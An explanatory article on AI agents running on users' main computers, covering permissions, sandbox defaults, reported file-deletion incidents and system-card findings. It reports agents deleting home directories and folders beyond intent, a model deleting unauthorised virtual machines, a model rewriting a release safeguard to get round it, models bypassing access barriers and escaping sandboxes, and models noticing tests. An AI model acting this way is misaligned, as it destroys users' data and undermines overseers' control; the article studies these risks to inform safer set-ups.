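# AI agents on a user's main computer: how errors spread and how far virtual machines contain them

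## What a personal AI agent can reach on a user's main computer

A personal AI agent is a program that lets a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, operate a computer on its user's behalf. The agent runs commands, edits files, opens web pages and sends messages itself, while a chatbot answers in text and leaves the user to act. Well-known examples are Claude Code and Claude Cowork from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and OpenClaw, an open-source project that first appeared in November 2025. Many people install these programs on the computer they use for everything else, which holds their documents, passwords and logged-in accounts, so one wrong command can destroy or expose data unrelated to the task. The possible damage depends first of all on what the agent can reach.

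### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is an action the program makes available to the model, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

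Suppose a user starts Codex in a folder and types "tidy this project folder". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that follow. The program on the laptop puts the request into a longer text, the prompt, along with a list of tools, the name of the current folder and some rules about permissions. It sends the prompt to the model, which runs on a remote server. The model can return either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool. Here it would probably request `ls`, the command that lists a folder's contents. The program runs `ls`, adds the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model.

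Suppose the listing shows two drafts of a report and two folders, `build` and `tmp_data`. The model requests a command that moves the older draft into a new archive folder, and the program runs it. The model then requests `rm -rf build tmp_data`, which deletes both folders and their contents without sending them to the trash. After one more `ls` to check, the model writes that the folder is tidy. This example took four commands, but a single turn can include hundreds, as Bolin points out. The lasting result is usually the changed files rather than the closing message.

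The model produces text, the program turns some of that text into actions on the disk, and the text that comes back is the model's only information about the computer. The listing in this example contained only names, so it did not show whether `tmp_data` was scratch material or the only copy of somebody's measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) warns that an instruction like "clean the folder" can hide `rm -rf`, or `git clean -xfd`, which deletes every file that the version-control program git does not track.

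OpenClaw and similar agents run the same loop inside a larger one. In the algorithm that Pirch and colleagues give for these agents, the program waits indefinitely for an event, such as a chat message or a scheduled time, and then starts the inner loop of model and tools. The user doesn't have to be at the keyboard.

### Why a command inherits the user's permissions

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls what each program may read, write or connect to, largely based on which user account the program runs under. When one program starts another, the new program normally runs under the same account. An agent that a person starts from a terminal therefore runs under that person's account. If the agent starts a shell and the shell starts `rm`, the kernel treats that `rm` just like one the person had typed.

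In OpenAI's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen writes that Codex runs with a real user's permissions and can do whatever that user can do, so OpenAI had to build separate limits around its commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

Desktop operating systems were originally designed to protect users from each other and the system from its users. Deleting system files usually requires an administrator's password, but a program the user runs can delete ten years of their photographs without one, because it has the user's own permissions. There are partial exceptions. macOS, for instance, requires the user's approval before a program first opens the Documents folder or an external drive, but a user who approves access for the terminal in effect approves it for any program the terminal starts.

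Rules inside the agent program can leave the same gap. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* explains that the Hermes agent's file-editing tools block writes to the folders where credentials usually sit. That restriction does not apply to its terminal tool, which runs as the same operating-system user. Hermes does check terminal commands against a list of dangerous patterns, but the guide describes this check as a guardrail for an honest but mistaken agent, not as containment.

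On an ordinary laptop, the user's permissions cover roughly the following:

- Personal files. Most of them sit in the home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files and settings, written `~` or `$HOME` on Mac and Linux.
- Synced cloud folders. Dropbox, iCloud Drive and OneDrive appear as ordinary folders, and the syncing program copies a deletion to the server and to the user's other devices.
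- Attached drives, including network drives and sometimes the disk with the backups on it.
- SSH keys and similar files. An SSH key is a file that proves the user's identity to a remote server. Keys for cloud services often lie in neighbouring folders such as `~/.aws`, and a program that can read an unprotected key can log in with it.
- Secrets in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. Developers often keep access keys for paid services there, and one short command prints them all.
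- Browser sessions. The browser's profile folder holds the cookies that keep websites logged in. Browsers encrypt many of these, but an agent that controls the browser itself has no need to read them, since the sites are already open to it.
- Messaging accounts. OpenClaw-style agents work across email, calendars and other accounts, and Pirch and colleagues note that they need the user's credentials to do so.

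If an agent makes an error with the files, folders and drives, the result is mostly lost data. Errors with the keys, sessions and accounts can spread beyond the laptop, to a company's servers or a friend's inbox.

### Blast radius, and the chance of a failure

An agent's blast radius is everything that a single failure could damage or expose, given what the agent can reach. It depends on the set-up as much as on the model. Running `rm -rf` on the wrong folder does little damage on a spare machine that holds only a copy of one project, but on a main laptop the same mistake could delete the home directory.

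Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic argues that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as models become more capable and people give them more access. As an example, the company says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May 2026 such access was routine.

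The expected loss from a failure is *p* × *D*, where *p* is its probability and *D* is the damage it would do. If training makes destructive mistakes ten times rarer, and the user responds by connecting things worth ten times as much, the expected loss stays the same but the worst case becomes ten times worse. Someone with one laptop and one set of family photographs has good reason to care more about the worst case than the average.

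The claim that access is growing is easy to believe, since anyone can watch people connecting more accounts. The claim that likelihood is falling rests more on Anthropic's word, because the post gives figures for how well particular defences worked at one point in time, not accident rates over several years. But the practical conclusion still holds if the decline is slower than Anthropic thinks, because a limit on *D* applies whatever *p* turns out to be.

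Anthropic sorts the possible causes of harm into three groups. User misuse can be malicious or careless, as when a user tells the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. External attackers work through the files, tools and network connections the agent uses, including by prompt injection, where text the agent reads makes it follow the attacker's instructions.

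The main concern here is model misbehaviour, especially honest mistakes. Better models do not simply remove the problem. Less capable models misread situations and make obvious errors. More capable models make fewer errors, but Anthropic finds them better at reaching a goal by routes nobody thought to forbid, and reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Misbehaviour can also be hard to distinguish from user misuse. If an agent told to "tidy this folder" deletes measurements, the fault could lie with the vague request or the hasty deletion. Limits on the agent's reach work regardless of who is at fault, because an agent cannot leak a key it could never reach.

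### Why people use the main computer anyway

Keeping an agent away from anything valuable shrinks its blast radius but, by Anthropic's account, also limits what it can do. The claude.ai website runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Anthropic calls both the blast radius and the ceiling on what Claude can do there minimal. Claude Code has access to the user's files, shell and network, and Anthropic writes that coding agents have limited usefulness without them.

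OpenAI faced the same problem on Windows. Wiesen considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine included with some editions of Windows, and acknowledged that it offered much stronger isolation. He rejected it partly because Windows Home lacks it, and partly because Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the user's tools. Windows Sandbox starts empty, so someone has to set it up and move files in and out.

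Users have even more reason to give this access to an assistant that handles mail and appointments, because it can't do that work without their accounts. Most of what such an agent could damage is also what it needs to be useful. Pirch and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's rapid spread to its convenience and easy setup. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-hosting site GitHub.

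### What four agents can touch by default

Software can restrict an agent's access in three main ways. A process sandbox uses the kernel to limit which files and network addresses a program and any processes it starts can use. A container gives a group of programs their own view of files and the network, but they share the real computer's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one and has its own kernel and disk. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* ranks it as the strongest separation of the three.

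To use OpenClaw, the user installs a process called the Gateway, which stays running, connects to chat services and holds the credentials for them. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, as it stood in September 2026, states that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the Gateway's computer without prompts. The project describes this set-up as intended for one trusted operator. A user can turn on a sandbox, but the Gateway still runs outside it. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* recommends the sandbox as a way to limit the damage but states that it is not a perfect boundary.

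Claude Code is a program that the user starts inside a project folder, from a terminal or a code editor. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* (November 2026), new interactive sessions start in auto mode, in which Claude can usually read and edit files in the working folder without asking, and a second model reviews most other actions, including shell commands. The first time Claude's file tools try to read something outside that folder, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it, and the user can give an answer that applies permanently. Claude Code also has an optional process sandbox, which is off by default and covers only shell commands. Without the sandbox, a command that passes review runs with all the permissions of the user's account. With it, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* (May 2026), commands can write only in the working folder by default but can still read nearly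 the whole computer.

Codex, which users can also install as a terminal program, an editor extension or a desktop app, has its sandbox on by default. With the default settings, it can read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in the workspace (the folder or folders the agent is meant to work in) and cannot connect to the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the workspace includes temporary folders, the project's git history is read-only, and Codex must ask before it edits files outside the workspace or goes online. The sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool. Bolin warns that it does not cover tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to other services), which must enforce their own limits.

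In default Codex, the first barrier to a mistaken `rm -rf` on the home directory is a limit enforced by the kernel. In default Claude Code, it is a check by the program itself, which has special handling for deletions of that kind that it recognises. Whether a less recognisable deletion elsewhere goes ahead depends on the reviewing model's judgement. Neither default does much to stop the agent reading private files.

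Claude Cowork is for office work, and its users may not know what a shell command is. Its design has changed quickly. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to a folder that the user chose. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, only shell commands and code ran in the virtual machine, while the agent loop ran directly on the computer and read and wrote files in the connected folders. Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork* now describes tasks that run on Anthropic's servers and connect to the user's computer when they need a local file or the browser. Isolation protects the computer from the code that Claude runs, but Anthropic cautions that it does not change what Claude can do through access the user has already granted. Claude can therefore still damage files in a connected folder, wherever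 its code runs, although Cowork asks before it permanently deletes files.

Default restrictions also protect only the users who keep them. Codex's full-access mode runs commands with all the user's permissions, without a sandbox or approval. Claude Code's nearest equivalent, bypass mode, skips nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. That figure predates the August change of default, which may have lowered it. Full access was also usually on when Codex deleted users' home directories in July 2026, according to a statement from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that Willison (2026) republished.

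## How agents have deleted users' files

From December 2025, people using Claude Code, Codex and similar agents reported that the agent had accidentally deleted personal files while cleaning up after another task. Several users published the command the agent had run. In most of these cases, the computer carried out the command correctly, but a path in it referred to the wrong location.

### How a shell command deletes files

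On Mac and Linux, the standard deletion command is `rm`, which deletes one or more targets separated by spaces. With the option `-r`, it works through a folder and all its subfolders, deleting the files and then each folder once it is empty. The option `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts and error messages about missing targets. Finder, the Mac's file browser, moves unwanted files to the Trash, a folder from which they can be restored. `rm` bypasses the Trash and removes the file's entry from the disk's index. The Windows command `rmdir /s /q` works in much the same way.

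Before `rm` starts, the shell rewrites the command, a step called expansion. It replaces a `~` at the start of a word with the path of the home directory, a variable such as `$HOME` with its current value, and `*` with the names of all matching files and directories. `rm` receives only the resulting list, so a stray `~` has the same effect as the home directory's path typed in full.

### A home directory at the end of a list

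On 8 December 2025 a Reddit user called u/LovesWorkin reported losing a home directory to Claude Code, according to Docker, a company that makes container software. The user had asked the agent to clean up packages in an old code repository. Willison (2025) republished the command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three targets are ordinary project folders. The fourth expands to the user's home directory, and the `-f` flag suppressed any confirmation prompt. A copy of the Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, lists the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders among the losses, as well as the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Claude wrote that list afterwards, when the user showed it the log. The list covers what the command would delete, and nobody had yet checked it against the disk.

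The log does not show why `~/` was there. The project may have contained a stray folder literally named `~`. A program that handles paths without a shell does not expand `~`, so if it is told to write to `~/cache`, it can create such a folder inside the project. In a listing, the folder appears beside `tests` and `plan` and looks like rubbish. But in a shell, `~` refers to the home directory. The safe form is `./~`, which means "the thing called `~` in this folder". This is a guess about the December case, but both people and models can make this mistake.

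### Variables that held the wrong value

On 10 July 2026, a day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the investor Matt Shumer reported that the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer was running Codex on a clean-up task in Ultra, a highly autonomous mode. A sub-agent (an agent that the main one starts for part of a job) was reviewing the work when it expanded `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped the process partway, after it had deleted most of the files.

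Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, named three conditions that most often lay behind such deletions, in the statement that Willison republished on 16 July:

- Codex was in full-access mode, with no sandbox and no auto review, the check by a second model.
- The model tried to override the `HOME` variable in order to define a temporary directory.
- It then deleted `$HOME` itself by mistake.

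Overriding `HOME` is a respectable trick. Many programs consult that variable to decide where to put their settings and caches, so pointing it at an empty folder during a test keeps the user's real settings clean. Sottiaux's statement includes no command, but this invented pair shows how the trick can go wrong:

`HOME=/tmp/test-home npm test`

`rm -rf "$HOME"`

The first line sets `HOME` to a scratch folder only for the command that runs the project's tests, so `rm` on the second line runs on the real home directory. The same thing happens if an agent changes the variable in one shell and cleans up in another, because each new shell starts with the original value. The model's context still shows `/tmp/test-home` a few lines earlier.

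The developer Joey Kudish described a related failure. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Sol finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he had not requested. A sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish had backups. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database the same week.

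OpenAI said the deletions happen extremely rarely but should not happen at all, even in the unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The company had already reported in its system card that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intent more often than GPT-5.5, though the absolute rates were low. In July, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, OpenAI was changing the standing instructions that Codex gives the model, steering users towards safer permission settings and adding further safeguards. It also promised a full post-mortem within days.

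Accounts of what OpenAI had changed by August are second-hand. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands, and extra training against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays The Decoder, adds that Codex now verifies the target before deleting it, and that OpenAI closed one way users could enter full-access mode unintentionally.

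The instruction about variables addresses only one cause of deletions and would not have stopped the December command, which contained no variable. A check on the target covers far more cases if it examines the path after expansion, but neither summary says whether it does. Because users could enter full access by accident, Sottiaux's first condition may not have been a choice for some of them, although it sounds like one.

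A variable with no value at all can do even more damage. On 19 July Udaya Kumar P L, who directs a project in Bengaluru that documents ancient inscriptions for the Mythic Society, was using Claude Code to clear an application's cache. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog account that draws on a public bug report, prints the command. Its core was this:

`sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*"`

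Here `sh -c` starts a second shell and gives it a line to run. The second shell was supposed to replace `$1` with the name of each cache folder. But the line was in double quotes, and a shell expands variables inside double quotes, so the first shell replaced `$1`, which was still empty, before the second one started. The result was `rm -rf ""/*`, an instruction to delete everything from the top of the file system down. Single quotes around the line would have prevented this.

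The Linux system ran in a virtual machine on a Windows computer, but the computer's C: and D: drives were accessible from inside it, and the deletion spread to them. Udaya shut the virtual machine down by hand after about four minutes. The society lost roughly 15% of its records, including the only known photographs of some sites.

### One folder, two names

File paths on Windows are another source of confusion, because agents there often use a shell that follows Unix conventions, in which `C:\Users` may appear as `/c/Users`.

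In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 deleted a developer's profile folder, the Windows equivalent of a home directory, after being asked for a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place. The misplaced backup had done no harm, but the agent tried to delete it. It apparently mistook the path beginning `/c/Users/` for the misplaced copy because it expected the `C:\Users\` form, and ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`, which deleted the real folder. It later explained, "Sorry, typo."

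Quotation marks cause trouble on Windows too. A post on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a sub-agent that tried to delete one temporary folder after converting a spreadsheet. The post, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, gives the command:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""`

Windows separates folders with a backslash, but a backslash directly before a quotation mark can also mean that the mark is part of the text. According to the poster, the quoted path therefore did not end where the agent intended, and the deletion ran through the whole D: drive. The poster gives a second cause, which is that the shell was working inside the folder it was deleting. The disk's change log recorded about 210,201 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The agent took the resulting error code to mean that the clean-up had failed, although the error messages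 named folders at the top of the drive. In another thread on the same forum, *Critical incident*, a reply acknowledges this kind of problem and mentions similar reports being tracked internally.

### Links that lead out of the folder

A correct, fully expanded path can still lead somewhere unexpected if the folder contains links. A junction is a Windows link from one folder to another. It looks like an ordinary folder to most programs, and opening it shows the contents of its target. Developers use junctions to make a large data folder appear inside a test set-up without copying it. Microsoft (2025) notes that, outside a sandbox, standard users can create junctions to any folder on the system without special rights.

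When a recursive deletion reaches a junction, it should remove the link and leave the target alone. A script that checks only whether an item is a folder will treat the junction as an ordinary folder and delete the target's contents. Even a script that checks for links can miss junctions. In Python, for instance, the usual test for a symbolic link returns false for a junction, and a separate test for junctions was added only in version 3.12.

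The accident of September 2026 followed this pattern. A developer had given Claude Code a set of repairs on software that analyses historical stock-options data. Most went well, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, but while rebuilding a test environment, the agent treated the junctions in it as real folders and followed them into the live working files. It deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The French site Developpez, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, traces the error to a clean-up script the agent had written. The deletion also wrecked the project's git data, including the stored history of earlier versions.

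### What the accidents have in common

Almost all of these deletions began as cleanup. The agents set out to remove old packages, a scratch folder, a cache, a misplaced backup or a stale test environment. A careful worker would clear these away too, and in most cases a correct version of the command would have done no harm, so a rule such as "never delete anything" is a difficult way to prevent such accidents. Requests that don't look risky can also lead to deletions. In November 2026, a law professor reportedly lost a syllabus and lecture notes while an agent was renumbering pages, a task that hardly requires deleting anything.

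The agent's usual mistake was about which files a path would refer to once the shell or file system had resolved it. In *Bad news* (2026), the developer Sebastien Guillemot describes a stranger case. He wanted agents to stop filling his disk with temporary files, and asked Claude Fable to build a mechanism that would clear them automatically. After a review he had not requested and an automatic switch to the older model Opus 4.8, the agent wrote a "safe" deletion script that was supposed to work only inside the temporary folder `/tmp`. To prove that the script would reject any other target, the agent ran it on his home directory, and the script deleted files there. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* puts the loss at 700 GB, including a week's work, and attributes it to a collision between variables. The agent had chosen the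 home directory on purpose, and its mistake was to test the safeguard on real files when an empty dummy folder would have worked just as well.

These mistakes became losses because the agents deleted files without moving them to the Trash. A user in an OpenAI forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, was surprised that Codex could not be limited to moving files to the recycle bin. Agents follow the conventions of the command line, where programmers want to remove scratch files and free disk space.

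Watching the screen is a poor defence against a recursive deletion, because a person has a realistic chance of stopping it only before the command starts. In the September case, 48,218 files disappeared in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal they are waiting for, and about 117 files would disappear in that time. Someone who has to notice an odd line, understand it and interrupt the program might need ten seconds, and would lose nearly 4,700 files. At the rate in the Cursor report, over 5,000 deletions a second, they would lose more than 50,000. They may not even see an odd line, because `rm` prints nothing while it succeeds. Shumer and Udaya both intervened by hand, but by then both had lost irreplaceable or extensive data.

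### How good the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for the July deletions in Codex, because OpenAI investigated a handful of reports and described a shared cause. The evidence for the December, August and September cases is mainly Reddit posts by the people affected, and the person who wrote the September post has since deleted it. Press coverage adds less evidence than the number of articles suggests, because several repeat one person's account. For example, SC Media UK credits TechRadar, which relied on one of the Reddit posts.

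A published command is stronger evidence than the account published with it, because anyone who knows the shell can work out what the command would do. The developer in the backup case wrote that Claude had wiped the "entire drive", but the command covers only one user's profile folder. The agents' own explanations call for more caution, because a model writes them afterwards from whatever the log contains, and a fluent explanation may still be wrong about the cause.

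None of these sources gives the total number of sessions, so a failure rate can't be calculated. Sottiaux's "handful" could be out of ten thousand long clean-up jobs or a hundred million, which would imply very different risks. Severe losses are also more likely to be publicised. Shumer's post drew millions of views, but someone who loses one folder and soon restores it has little reason to write about it. The cases show how bad a single failure can be and how it happens, but almost nothing about its probability, the *p* in the expected loss.

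### Whether any deletion happened inside a sandbox

Vaughan (2026) states in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion happened in full-access mode, without the protection of Codex's sandbox or approval settings. Sottiaux wrote only that the deletions "most commonly" happened that way. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so its users' accidents probably happened without a sandbox too.

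In the OpenAI forum thread about Windows, a user asked Codex to move a project folder, then found that other files in the parent folder were gone and sarcastically thanked Codex for its great sandbox. The remark suggests that the user believed the sandbox was on, but does not establish that it was. Another user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* lost about 240 GB of data and admitted turning on full access because Codex could not create files inside the sandbox without using Python scripts.

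The pattern is stronger evidence that the sandbox reduces deletions if more sessions run inside it. Suppose the sandbox made no difference to deletions. If half of all Codex sessions ran inside it, the chance that five independent reports would all come from sessions outside it would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. If only a tenth did, the chance would be 59%, and the pattern would be very weak evidence. The two groups of users probably differ as well, since people turn on full access for long, unsupervised jobs, which are the ones that end in large clean-ups.

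How the deletions happened is better evidence than how many there were. A kernel that blocks writes outside the workspace would have blocked `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, regardless of the model's reasoning about `$HOME`, unless the home directory was the workspace. It would still have allowed an agent to delete anything inside the workspace, including the only copy of a user's measurements.

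## Why an agent's mistakes are hard to predict

An agent that cleans up a copy of a folder without mistakes may still make mistakes on the real folder. Such a test is more reliable for ordinary programs, which usually do the same thing whenever they receive the same input. An agent's model chooses its words partly at random, so the agent may act differently the second time. Users also leave most limits unstated, every computer is arranged differently, and a capable model may reach its goal by a route nobody thought to test.

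### One request, several possible commands

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model draws one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The software adds that token to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities for the next one.

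Take the earlier example of an agent tidying a folder that contains `tmp_data`. Suppose the model is about to write the first word of a command that deals with `tmp_data`, with these invented probabilities:

| Next token | What the command would do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `ls` | List the folder's contents | 0.62 |
| `mv` | Move the folder to an archive | 0.30 |
| `rm` | Delete the folder | 0.08 |

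If a hundred people with identical folders made the same request, about eight would lose `tmp_data` at this step. Someone who tried the request ten times on copies of the folder would have a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of never seeing the deletion, and might conclude the agent was careful.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.5 the three figures become about 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. At *T* = 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which here is `ls`.

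A model at temperature zero should give the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt, but often it doesn't, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which comes out as 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

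In passages quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines argued in September 2025 that a model can answer the same prompt differently mainly because the load on the server varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips arrange their sums, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The differences are minute, but when two tokens are almost tied they can change which one comes first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. Thinking Machines considered this a bigger cause than the common explanation, which was that graphics chips do many calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order.

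Engineers can remove this variation by making the calculations independent of the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI code-editing software, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. The fix made all the outputs match but added about 34% overhead.

Repeatable behaviour can still be unsafe. If `rm` had been the most likely token, the agent would have deleted the folder for all hundred users at temperature zero. An agent on a working computer also rarely receives the same prompt twice, because the file listings and earlier messages in it keep changing.

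### Limits that nobody stated

Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder doesn't usually add that it should leave the photographs alone and stay out of the online bank. They couldn't list everything they would object to, and they expect the agent to infer the rest. For actions the instructions don't mention, the agent needs a default, which can lean towards allowing them or forbidding them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to eagerness to finish the task combined with an overly permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats an action as acceptable unless the user has clearly ruled it out.

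In one case inside OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, which the company calls 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed running processes, and forcibly removed worktrees, which are working copies of a git project. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected. Sol acted as if it had permission to delete any three machines. Nobody had told it to spare machine 5, but most people would think that permission to delete three named machines covers only those three.

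To estimate how common such behaviour is, OpenAI replayed coding sessions by its own staff. It kept the beginning of each session and had the new model, Sol, write the final turn, while another model imitated the computer's responses. A monitoring model then graded the turn for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off a monitoring system. Sol reached that level more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar-sized increase in real use by its staff. The company suspects that this is partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings. The effect could be stronger when standing instructions told the model to keep going.

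OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above in 54,218 replayed tasks, or about one in 743. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, received 34, or about one in 1,595. At Sol's rate, a person who gave it 20 such tasks a day could expect one flag about every 37 working days. This is only a rough guide for home users, because OpenAI warns that its staff's work differs from outside use, and the flags cover many problems besides lost files, including unauthorised use of credentials.

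Stating a limit does help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises for the same system card. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so these figures may overstate what it would do to real targets. The comparison still suggests that an explicit prohibition prevents most violations of it, but users can only prohibit actions they have thought of.

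An agent that treated every unmentioned step as forbidden would have to stop and ask so often that it would save its user little work. OpenAI also tests whether its models avoid tasks by asking for needless confirmation.

### Test computers and real ones

Developers usually test agents in environments built for testing. A main computer has accumulated years of oddly named folders, links to other drives, and settings that somebody changed and forgot. The `$HOME` deletions and the accident with Windows junctions both depended on details of this kind. A test suite can include a few such details but not all their combinations. Twenty yes-or-no differences between computers, such as whether the Documents folder is on an external drive, allow more than a million combinations (2²⁰).

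OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made while the agent was working. An agent working alone in a folder has some reason to treat an unexpected change as left over from its own work and undo it, but on a shared computer the change may be hours of the user's work. OpenAI therefore trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. It also instructed Codex to clarify such conflicts with the user before continuing. Other agents may also be changing the same files, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) notes.

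Some models also recognise that they are being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed this in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. If a model is more careful when a task looks like a test, its results will look better than its behaviour on a user's laptop. OpenAI checked for this by excluding every case in which Astra or Sol wrote that it might be in a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This supports the comparison between the two models, but the check can't exclude cases in which a model recognised a possible test without writing it down.

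### Why more capable models still surprise their users

OpenAI's results also fit Anthropic's observation that more capable models find routes nobody thought to forbid. In one of the replayed tasks, the user wanted to release emergency changes directly from an unreviewed branch (a separate line of a project's code), but a safeguard allowed releases only from the main branch. Astra edited the release script to allow an exception, then tried to use it. The steps were competent, and a weaker model might have failed at the first. To catch this in advance, a tester would have had to imagine that the agent might rewrite the safeguard.

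OpenAI tested how its models respond to warnings and access errors. Each run was set in a simulated workplace and began just after the model had met one of these barriers. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the additional safeguards in its products.

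Astra is the more capable of the two, so these results are evidence against a simple rule that more capable models break more limits. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.5 and showed more severity-3 behaviour. Ability seems to give a model ways to break limits, while training influences whether it uses them. A user can therefore learn little from a new model's higher coding score about whether it is more or less restrained than the old one.

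### What a clean test record can show

Suppose an agent causes a disaster with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no disaster in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the 3/*n* bound the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, at least one failure would have appeared more than 95% of the time, so seeing no failures rules out such rates with 95% confidence.

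Testing an agent without seeing a disaster doesn't rule out a low disaster rate. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a person who gives an agent 20 jobs a day for 250 days a year would expect five disasters a year. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test results don't show which. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take three million clean runs.

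A small test that finds no failures can rule out only relatively high failure rates. OpenAI tested whether misleading notifications could lead its always-on agents, called dots, which run on Astra, to take inappropriate actions. It observed a misalignment rate of 0.00% across 151 tasks, but by the rule of three, a test of that size excludes only rates above about 2%. In the system card reporting this result, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

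The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble later use. Three thousand repetitions of one job in one folder would be good evidence about that job in that folder, but poor evidence about a folder with a junction in it. If disasters happen mainly on a few unusual set-ups and the test includes none of them, people with those set-ups could face a high risk even after a million clean runs.

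### OpenAI's tests of accidental data destruction

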